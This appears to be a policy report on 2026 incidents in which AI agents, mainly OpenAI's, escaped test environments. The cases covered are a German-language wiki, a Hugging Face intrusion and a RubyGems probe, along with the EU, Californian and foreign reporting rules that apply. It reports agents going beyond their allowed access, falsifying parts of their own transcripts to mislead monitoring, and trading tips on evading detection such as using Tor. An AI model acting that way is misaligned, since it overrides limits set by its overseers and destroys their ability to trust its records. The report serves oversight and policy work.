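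| 29 July–16 August | METR and Redwood staff visit OpenAI | Three outsiders saw about 1,300 transcripts |
| Late August | Researchers find DseWiki | A small group working from public pages |
| 4–5 September | The researchers publish, and OpenAI confirms | The public; OpenAI alone still had the logs |

The attack on Hugging Face began five days before the company disclosed it. The first public report of the DseWiki incident came 103 days after the first posts, although the posts were on an open website the whole time.

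### Why the moderator's clean-up warned nobody

Somebody noticed the wiki posts within nine days of the first one, completing the first of the eight steps from noticing to acting. The process seems to have failed at the second step, recognising that AI was involved. Lists of links on an abandoned wiki look like the advertising spam that such sites have attracted for decades, and people normally delete spam.

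The posts in mid-June revealed much more about their origin. The posters called themselves agents, and about half used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But a moderator who is deleting thousands of pages in alphabetical order doesn't need to read them. Spammers also often borrow the names of well-known companies, so a username would have given a moderator little reason to call anyone.

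If the moderator had guessed correctly, the complaint would have been that unknown software had filled an unused website with text, which took a few hours' unpaid work to clean up. Any police force or cybersecurity agency would have given that low priority. The European Commission's AI Office, the obvious body for a complaint about a model, didn't start enforcing its rules until August. There is no sign that any authority heard about the June clean-up. It is unknown whether anyone connected with the wiki contacted one later, because Leitner told Satter and Seetharaman that he would "prefer not to answer" that question.

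The other sites show the same effect of splitting reports as the Poisson example. The owner of the chemistry wiki had nearly 30 strange edits over about two months, and many other sites had only a few posts. Each owner could reasonably ignore what was on their own site. The pattern became visible only when the volunteers put together pages hosted in Austria, Canada, Poland and the United States. A shared register of incidents would not have helped, because none of these owners is known to have reported anything.

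OpenAI did not share information with the wiki's operator either. If OpenAI staff did visit the wiki in June, they knew what had caused the problem while the moderator was still dealing with it. A short message to the operator would have given someone in Europe the missing half of the evidence ten weeks before the researchers published it.

### Why naming the culprit took OpenAI's records

The researchers showed that AI agents had almost certainly written the posts. The edits came faster than people can type and concentrated on the narrow technical questions that AI companies use to test their models. It was harder to establish whose agents they were. The evidence pointing to OpenAI included the usernames and the fact that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. TechSpot also lists requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool and visits from internet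 addresses that OpenAI owns.

None of this proves that OpenAI was the source. The Next Web points out that anyone can name an account after an AI company and that Azure hosts much besides OpenAI's work. A rival or a prankster could have rented Azure servers and chosen the same names. The visits from OpenAI's own addresses are stronger evidence, since an outsider would struggle to fake them, but they show only that OpenAI staff were interested in the wiki. An employee might have visited because a colleague had noticed something odd there. Together, the clues made OpenAI by far the most likely source, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

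Only OpenAI could settle the question with certainty, by matching the posts to its records of what its agents had done. Its confirmation on 5 September did so in a day. Hugging Face had been in a similar position in July. It could see from its systems that an intruder had entered and what the intruder did there, but OpenAI held the agents' instructions, the test they were meant to be taking and their messages to one another.

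So it matters who can make a developer keep its records and hand them over. The Next Web reports that fifteen American state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence on the Hugging Face attack. An Austrian official looking into DseWiki would have had to ask OpenAI, the AI Office or the American authorities for equivalent evidence.

The developer's records are imperfect evidence. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The investigators detected these changes but may have missed others. An authority that obtains a developer's logs would therefore be wise to compare them with records the agents could not alter, such as the victim's own.

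### What Washington and Brussels heard

After the Hugging Face breach, two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said in September that the company had refused to answer their questions. If OpenAI officials already knew about DseWiki when the letter arrived, a truthful reply would have had to mention it or explain why it was not similar. As members of the minority party, Ryan and Casar could not compel a reply, and according to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose such an incident. Casar also wrote to the company about the narrow scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

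The European Commission was told more, though it is unclear exactly how much. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI also reported the DseWiki incident. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took questions about it on 7 September, and Reuters took his answers to mean that the company had filed a report (*OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Several other outlets said the same. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki incident.

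Regnier may have been talking about the earlier report. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) quotes him as saying "We have indeed received an incident report", which doesn't specify the incident. Journalists who had just asked about the wiki would naturally have assumed he meant the wiki. This is a guess, and the Commission may equally have received a document that it did not regard as a formal report.

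Regnier would not say when any report on DseWiki arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing the whole question. A report sent in June would have warned the Commission, while one sent on 5 or 6 September would have told it little that it could not read in the news.

A third episode followed the same course. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the matter and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

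Brussels received a formal notification about the Hugging Face incident, while two members of Congress got no answers to their questions about it. Neither Brussels nor Washington is known to have heard about the wiki incident before the researchers published, so the known difference between the two capitals is limited to Hugging Face. OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide, without naming them or saying what it had told them.

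The episode strengthened the view in Brussels that the AI Office should not wait for companies to report incidents. Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, who wants the Office to obtain access to models and evaluate them itself "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". Such access might well reveal that a model tends to behave like this, but it would not by itself have shown that agents were writing on a website in Graz, because that information was in OpenAI's logs and on the website.

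On 16 September, OpenAI published its promised framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed more cases. A week earlier, it had said that a wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face incident.

### Searching the open web for traces

The discovery of DseWiki is the clearest example so far of people detecting an AI incident entirely from public traces. The researchers did not need permission from OpenAI, the wiki's owner or any government, and no confidentiality rule applied to pages that anyone could read. Borders made no difference either. The search began with a wiki hosted in Austria and led within days to sites in three other countries, with a German volunteer, a Californian nonprofit and a former congressional aide all working on the same material.

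The investigators could also check one another's work. The Nightingale group published its data, and Willison turned it into a public, searchable database. Several investigators then found many of the same sites in different ways, some by matching strings of text and others by matching usernames or unusual research topics. An authority that receives a confidential report can't easily get this kind of independent confirmation.

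Luck played a large part, though. The researchers started looking only because Hugging Face had disclosed its own incident. They were working through the kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, and one of the first wikis on their list produced a lead. They might have found less if they had begun a few months later or if the moderator had been more thorough.

Nobody can say how much the volunteers missed, either. Von Arx told Satter and Seetharaman, "We have no idea how much is out there." If the volunteers published full lists, the overlap between them would allow a rough estimate, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many they catch twice. Kenneth DeGraff, the former congressional aide, found at least 10 sites, and Yoon found 18. If eight sites were on both lists (an invented figure), the estimated total would be 10 × 18 / 8, or about 22. The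 true number would probably be higher, because the method assumes independent searches and both men had the same wiki to start from. Both men would also have missed agents that used different names and phrases.

False alarms are likely to become more of a problem. The agents' usernames and phrases have been public since 4 September, so anyone can plant imitations. Edits dated May to July in the histories of unrelated sites are much harder to forge and will remain the best evidence for this episode. Researchers looking for the next episode won't have such strong evidence if its traces date from after 4 September.

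Some website operators have since started checking for such agents themselves. In October, the organisation behind Wikipedia said it had found signs that OpenAI's agents had edited its pages and greatly increased its traffic, as WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) reports. Wikipedia has engineers who monitor its servers, and by October they knew that such agents existed, whereas a lone moderator in June had neither advantage.

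The evidence from the DseWiki case suggests that no monitoring led to a public warning. The Next Web goes a little further, concluding that the companies' automatic monitoring does not work because neither OpenAI's systems nor Microsoft's caught the activity. That may be right, but if OpenAI staff did stop the agents on 22 June, something had alerted them, and nobody outside the company knows what it was.

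Searching for public traces finds only agents that write where others can read, which is its greatest weakness. The DseWiki agents left messages on an open site under names that pointed to their developer, even as some of them exchanged advice on hiding, including the use of Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their 70,000 messages and files through a system inside OpenAI, where no web search would have found them.

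## What developers must report in the European Union, California and elsewhere

OpenAI held the records that explained both incidents, so what the authorities learned depended on what the company volunteered and what the law required it to report. The EU and California both had rules in force by the summer of 2026, but these required OpenAI to report little, because their reporting thresholds (the degree of harm or risk at which a developer must tell an authority) mostly cover deaths, injuries and large-scale damage. As far as anyone knows, the agents on DseWiki and at Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone.

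### The European duty

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to track serious incidents. They must report these to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities.

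Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The threshold for reporting is high. According to the law firm Freshfields, draft Commission guidance calls a disruption irreversible when the operator can't reliably restore service without a long delay, for instance because it has to rebuild equipment or has lost patient records. Violations of fundamental rights count only if they are serious and affect many people. If an agent knocked out a hospital's booking system for an afternoon and nobody was harmed, the developer would probably not have to report it.

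The EU's code of practice sets deadlines in days for reporting incidents, which the Act does not. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

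The five-day category doesn't match the Act, whose definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has said that serious incidents include them, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that this guidance isn't binding. A signatory that follows the code would therefore report some cyberattacks that a company relying only on the Act's text could leave unreported. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web.

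When a developer reports a serious incident, it must include any patterns from its monitoring that may be connected to the incident, and the code gives data on near misses as an example. Developers don't have to report a near miss to EU authorities if it isn't connected to a serious incident.

### California and the states that followed it

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the limit shrinks to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute lists four kinds of incident, the first three of which appear in the California Assembly analysis in these terms:

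1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

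"Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed, so it works as a very narrow rule on near misses.

California's law clearly covers internal models, which a developer tests or uses itself but has not released. The reporting section, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires each report to state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send Cal OES an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Most escapes fall outside California's reporting threshold because they don't do enough damage, whereas in Europe it is also unclear whether the law applies to unreleased models.

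New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition. The much broader bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That wording would have fitted the Hugging Face case far better than the final version does.

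Federal pre-emption remains a threat to all three laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order can't override a state statute by itself, and at the end of November 2026 Fischer and Presta still expected the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on time. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, defends the three states' basic approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

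### Washington, London, Beijing and everywhere else

No US federal statute clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what prompted the White House to try to fill this gap. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice copy of the form failed to load. Anthropic had itself reported this to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding, without a statute behind it, that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. The day after his appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Developers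 may well comply with the demand because they have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House.

In 2024, Shaffer Shane, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described AI incident reporting as a gap in UK regulation. He proposed that the technology ministry build the capacity to investigate incidents, perhaps starting with a pilot database. Frontier developers in the UK still appear to have no general duty to report incidents. British data protection law gives the organisation responsible for personal data 72 hours to report most leaks, but that organisation may not know that an AI agent was involved.

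China's rules on generative AI services require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. They don't apply to developers that have not offered a service to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal models. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a larger incident and most other network operators four hours. These are the shortest deadlines in any of the laws compared here, but they depend on the size of the disruption or data leak. Neither set of rules would require a developer to report an agent that escaped a test without causing a large disruption or data leak.

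| Jurisdiction | Who tells whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Internal models | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of systemic-risk models tell the AI Office | Four kinds of serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Disputed | Only as background to a serious incident |
| California | Frontier developers tell Cal OES | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes | Only dangerous deception |
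| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Frontier developers tell state authorities | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| US federal government | Developers tell federal officials, at the White House's demand | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately", with no statute behind it | Probably | Unclear |
| UK | No general duty on frontier developers | – | – | – | – |
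| China | Service providers and network operators tell regulators | Illegal content; larger cybersecurity incidents | One to four hours for cybersecurity incidents | Not under the generative AI rules | No |

Most countries have no such reporting rule and rely on the developer's goodwill. After discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government. It then emailed a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

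### Four incidents under the rules

Besides DseWiki and Hugging Face, two other incidents in 2026 test the thresholds. In the RubyGems incident, researchers allege that OpenAI's agents looked for a way to exploit a flaw, while OpenAI describes the tasks as harmless. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Anthropic has published a report on breakouts by its own models.

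The verdicts on the legal tests in this table are readings of the texts, except where an official has given a view.

| Incident | Known harm | EU Act's definition | EU code's deadline | California's definition | What authorities received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | Some hours of clean-up | Almost certainly not met | None clearly applies | Not met, unless the deception clause applies | Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed an EU report |
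| Hugging Face | Intrusion into a company's systems with stolen credentials | Arguable | Five days | Not met, according to state officials | OpenAI notified the AI Office |
| RubyGems | None confirmed | Not met on OpenAI's account | Five days, if the researchers are right and the breach was serious | Not met | No formal report, according to the Commission |
| Anthropic's model | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Arguable at most | Five days, if the breaches were serious | Not met, as far as is known | Documents that Anthropic gave the Commission voluntarily |

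The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case to classify. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it, since it caused none of the four kinds of harm. The best argument that the definition does cover it is probably that the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an intrusion that exposed many Europeans' data could qualify. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to customers or partners, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but that doesn't settle whether the definition applies, because a cautious company may report an event even if it believes the law doesn't require it to.

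The other two OpenAI cases suggest that the company isn't always so cautious. Euractiv infers from the missing RubyGems report that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. That inference seems fair, although the law leaves plenty of room for a narrow reading. According to The Next Web, there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences.

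California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI, a research organisation. KQED reports that this is because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason holds for three of the four categories. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the exclusion belongs to the deception clause and applies to tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents also falsified parts of some transcripts, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring, and the DseWiki agents swapped advice on avoiding detection. The case is therefore closer than the officials' answer suggests, although a prosecutor using the clause would still have difficulty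 proving a materially higher risk of a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### Does the EU Act reach a model that nobody has released?

The dispute over Europe's threshold matters only if the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude that the exemption puts such testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports their conclusion, because it excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

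Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Andrš warns companies more generally not to assume that a model escapes the Act because it stays in-house. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

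There are at least three ways round the exemption, and they are not equally good.

KQED reports that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it called "pre-release". That phrasing suggests that Sol was already on the market, although MLex describes the models as unreleased. If Sol was on the market, the exemption can't cover it, because it applies only to work done before a model goes on the market. This argument rests on a straightforward reading of the text, but it makes the attack a weaker precedent than it looks, because the next escape may involve only an internal model.

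Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, whether internal or external. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, offers some support. It says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights, which implies that the duties might apply to internal use that fails either condition. That could well include a model that writes most of a developer's commercial software, but is much less likely to include one undergoing a hacking test. Geography is a further obstacle, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

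Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so it would not cover OpenAI's test if the agent's escape turned it into a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. It would be odd if a developer that deliberately tested an agent on the public internet had more duties than one that let it out by accident. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face.

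So those who say the Hugging Face incident was reportable have a decent case if a released model took part. If an incident was caused only by an internal model that a developer is still testing, the exemption's defenders read the text more accurately, though the result makes little sense as policy. Lagodinsky concludes that the EU needs to update the Act if the exemption is that broad. Andrš adds that this is urgent because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and much of that work involves internal models.

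### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been requesting information from AI companies rather than imposing penalties. Its first requests went to more than 30 companies worldwide, MLex reports. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

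OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their incidents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises, the AI Office judged the material insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. A company that gives incomplete information in reply to a formal request risks a fine. Uuk notes in a newsletter on the Act that the Commission sent more questions in November, asking about the number of incidents, how the two companies had changed their safeguards, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

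Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, therefore seems too pessimistic in telling MLex that the Office can do no more than impose fines and can't keep a model off the European market. He has a stronger point when he doubts that a restriction would achieve much while a model remains available on the internet. It would achieve even less against a model used only inside the company that developed it, because that model isn't on the European market.

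California has moved faster, though not under its AI law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

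*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state says that in one case agents gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one storing the company's passwords and keys. The complaint also says that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. It describes OpenAI's response to the subpoena as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

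No court has ruled on any of this yet. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces, and it pointed to the technical report it has published since the attack. The reply is partly persuasive, given the incidents at Anthropic and Google, but it doesn't dispute the count of 80.

In the suit, California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on SB 53's threshold, which is presumably one reason the state chose them. California wants an injunction, repayment of profits and $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the fines would total $200,000. They could be much larger if it counted each user OpenAI allegedly misled as a violation.

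According to Fischer and Presta, no known breakout has clearly met the definition in California's reporting law, so a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to file a report. California learned the figure of 80 only because Hugging Face caught an intruder and the attorney general then investigated. Other states are also pressing OpenAI, and a coalition of attorneys general has demanded more transparency about the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

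### Lowering the threshold, and what it would cost

GovAI's policy brief, written by Zaheed Kara in September, makes seven recommendations for the European and American state laws:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
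4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would probably have brought all four incidents under the law, at least if near misses included an agent posting on somebody else's website. The third would prevent a developer from setting the limits of an inquiry in the way OpenAI did for the investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Better attribution might have helped the DseWiki moderator recognise where the posts came from.

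Ziosi and colleagues support the general direction. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for future policy, and they want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the law's reporting threshold is too high, because it didn't require a report on Hugging Face.

A lower threshold would, however, produce many more reports for the authorities to read. Suppose five developers each lost control of their agents 80 times in a year and reported every case. (OpenAI's figure covers an unknown period, and the rest of this example is invented.) Two analysts spending two working days on each report could deal with about 220 of the 400. If they read the reports in order of arrival, they would have roughly an even chance of missing the most important one. The authority could hire more analysts. It could also ask for a short form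 for near misses and a full report only for the worst cases. The EU code already lets a developer group similar incidents, so a developer whose 1,200 agents found the same message board wouldn't need to file 1,200 reports.

How much an authority should collect depends on how it will use the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and lists several uses for reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. All of these benefit from large numbers of minor cases. An office that responds to emergencies needs a few urgent reports, and the rest would distract it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, leans towards emergency response,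 emphasising getting timely, actionable information to the right people. Cal OES will have to serve both purposes, because it is an emergency office that the legislature has also asked to gather evidence.

Getting developers to report candidly is harder. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Developers will have noticed that the figure of 80 in California's complaint came from OpenAI itself. If every near miss could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would write the reports, and engineers might become careful about what they put in writing. This is the argument for GovAI's safe harbour. But a careless company could file a report mainly to protect itself, so the protection would have to exclude the negligence that led to the incident.

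A duty to report the failures a developer discovers also falls most heavily on developers that look for them, whatever the reporting threshold. Anthropic found its cases by auditing its own past tests, and received a formal request from Brussels as a result. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, it and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly admitted to containment failures. KQED warns that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers didn't mean that they had none, and Google's later admission supports this. Unless the law also requires developers to keep their logs and search them, the company with the worst monitoring will appear to have the fewest failures.

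## What an authority may pass to a foreign government

Even a developer that searches its logs and reports every failure tells only the authorities that the law names. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Californian company reports to the AI Office that an agent running on one of its released models broke into a hospital network in Lyon and disrupted treatment, seriously harming a patient. The report contains:

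1. a summary giving the date, the model and what the agent did
2. excerpts from the agent's logs, which include the names of hospital staff
3. an explanation of how the developer's monitoring works and why it missed the agent
4. a description of a flaw in widely used login software, which the agent exploited and the software's makers have not yet fixed.

The French cybersecurity agency then sends the AI Office a classified note about the customer who directed the agent. Hospitals in London, Washington, Sacramento and Singapore use the same login software, so officials there have good reason to want the file.

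### Leaving Brussels

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to keep confidential what they obtain in their work, in order to protect trade secrets, investigations, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. Officials may request only data that they strictly need, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. If a foreign authority asks for the Lyon file two years later, officials may already have deleted it.

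Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and EU governments to give confidential information to a foreign authority on four conditions:

- the exchange is necessary
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements
- the recipient is a "regulatory authority"
- a confidentiality arrangement, meaning an agreement under which the recipient promises to guard what it receives, guarantees adequate protection.

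The Commission can still refuse a request that meets all four, because the paragraph permits an exchange without requiring one.

Authorities can share warnings more easily than other information, because under paragraph 4 the secrecy rules don't affect their rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. The paragraph creates no new rights, and it is unclear how far "cross-border" reaches beyond the EU. But the AI Office could probably tell all four capitals that agents are exploiting a flaw in certain login software, as long as it left out the hospital, the developer's monitoring and the details of the attack.

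The French note raises the issue of originator control, the rule that a recipient of secret information may pass it on only with the consent of the body that supplied it. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has such a rule. Authorities may not disclose what they exchange in confidence without the "prior agreement" of the authority it came from, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The AI Act requires only "prior consultation", so the AI Office could in principle hear France's objection and pass the note on anyway. The AI Act's provision is also badly drafted, and may apply only to information about high-risk systems that police, border or asylum authorities use. France's main protection is that the note is classified, which brings in stricter rules.

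Amendments to the Act in July 2026 did not change Article 78, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office new powers to inspect certain AI systems. It lets the Office use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, so a foreign police force would probably not get such a document for a fraud case. The Office must share what its outside experts find while monitoring these systems with the relevant authorities of EU countries, but any sharing outside the Union is optional.

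A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours trade secrets over regulatory scrutiny, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. Paragraph 5 already allows something similar for foreign regulators, but in practice it is difficult to find a foreign body that meets its conditions.

### Four possible destinations

UK AISI is the obvious British recipient, but it may not count as a regulatory authority, the term the AI Act uses. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that UK AISI, unlike the AI Office, neither enforces rules nor investigates infringements. A literal reading would exclude the British body best able to understand the report. The Cyber Resilience Act uses the looser term "relevant authorities", which would easily include UK AISI.

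Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, would pass that test, and the Commission signed an administrative arrangement with it in May 2024. But the arrangement supports enforcing laws on online platforms and search engines, so it is unlikely to cover an AI agent in a hospital. *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes cooperation as mostly dialogue, information exchange and joint work in international forums. The briefing mentions no confidentiality arrangement for AI, although an unpublished one could exist.

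Singapore looks more promising. In November 2024 it signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with the EU that covers information exchange, as Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced in *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*. The Singaporean participants are the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media, and a university centre that serves as the country's AI safety institute and has the same problem as UK AISI. The two sides later "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" the arrangement, according to the ministry's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting*, which suggests much of the work remained. An agreement to exchange information may not guarantee confidentiality, so the Commission would have to check the arrangement's terms before sending logs or trade secrets.

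The US federal government has no regulator for frontier models, and CAISI is an even weaker candidate than UK AISI. California has authorities with legal powers over developers, but it is not a country, and the US Constitution requires the consent of Congress for a state's agreements with foreign powers. States do sign non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, though it is doubtful that such a memorandum could "guarantee" confidentiality.

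So the full Lyon file probably can't go to any of the four without further legal work. Singapore's regulator has the best chance of receiving it.

### A report filed in Sacramento

Suppose the company also reports the incident to Cal OES, because it lost control of its model and someone was injured. SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), allows Cal OES or the attorney general to pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It lists no foreign authority. It doesn't expressly forbid other recipients, but a cautious lawyer would treat the list as complete. Even before passing a report to the listed recipients, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

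The developers' summaries of risks from internal models are even harder to share. The list of permitted transfers includes incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not these summaries, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. California may therefore lack clear authority to share them even with the federal government, although they are the documents that best describe models nobody outside the company has used.

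A foreign official can't avoid these limits by filing a public-records request, because the law exempts the reports. The anonymised yearly summary will be easier to obtain, but it may appear many months after an incident and won't name the developer.

In an emergency, the developer itself may have to alert an authority abroad. SB 53 requires developers to report imminent danger to an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and gives law enforcement and public safety agencies "with jurisdiction" as examples. The wording isn't limited to American bodies, so if an AI agent were still active in a Lyon hospital, the appropriate authority might well be the French police.

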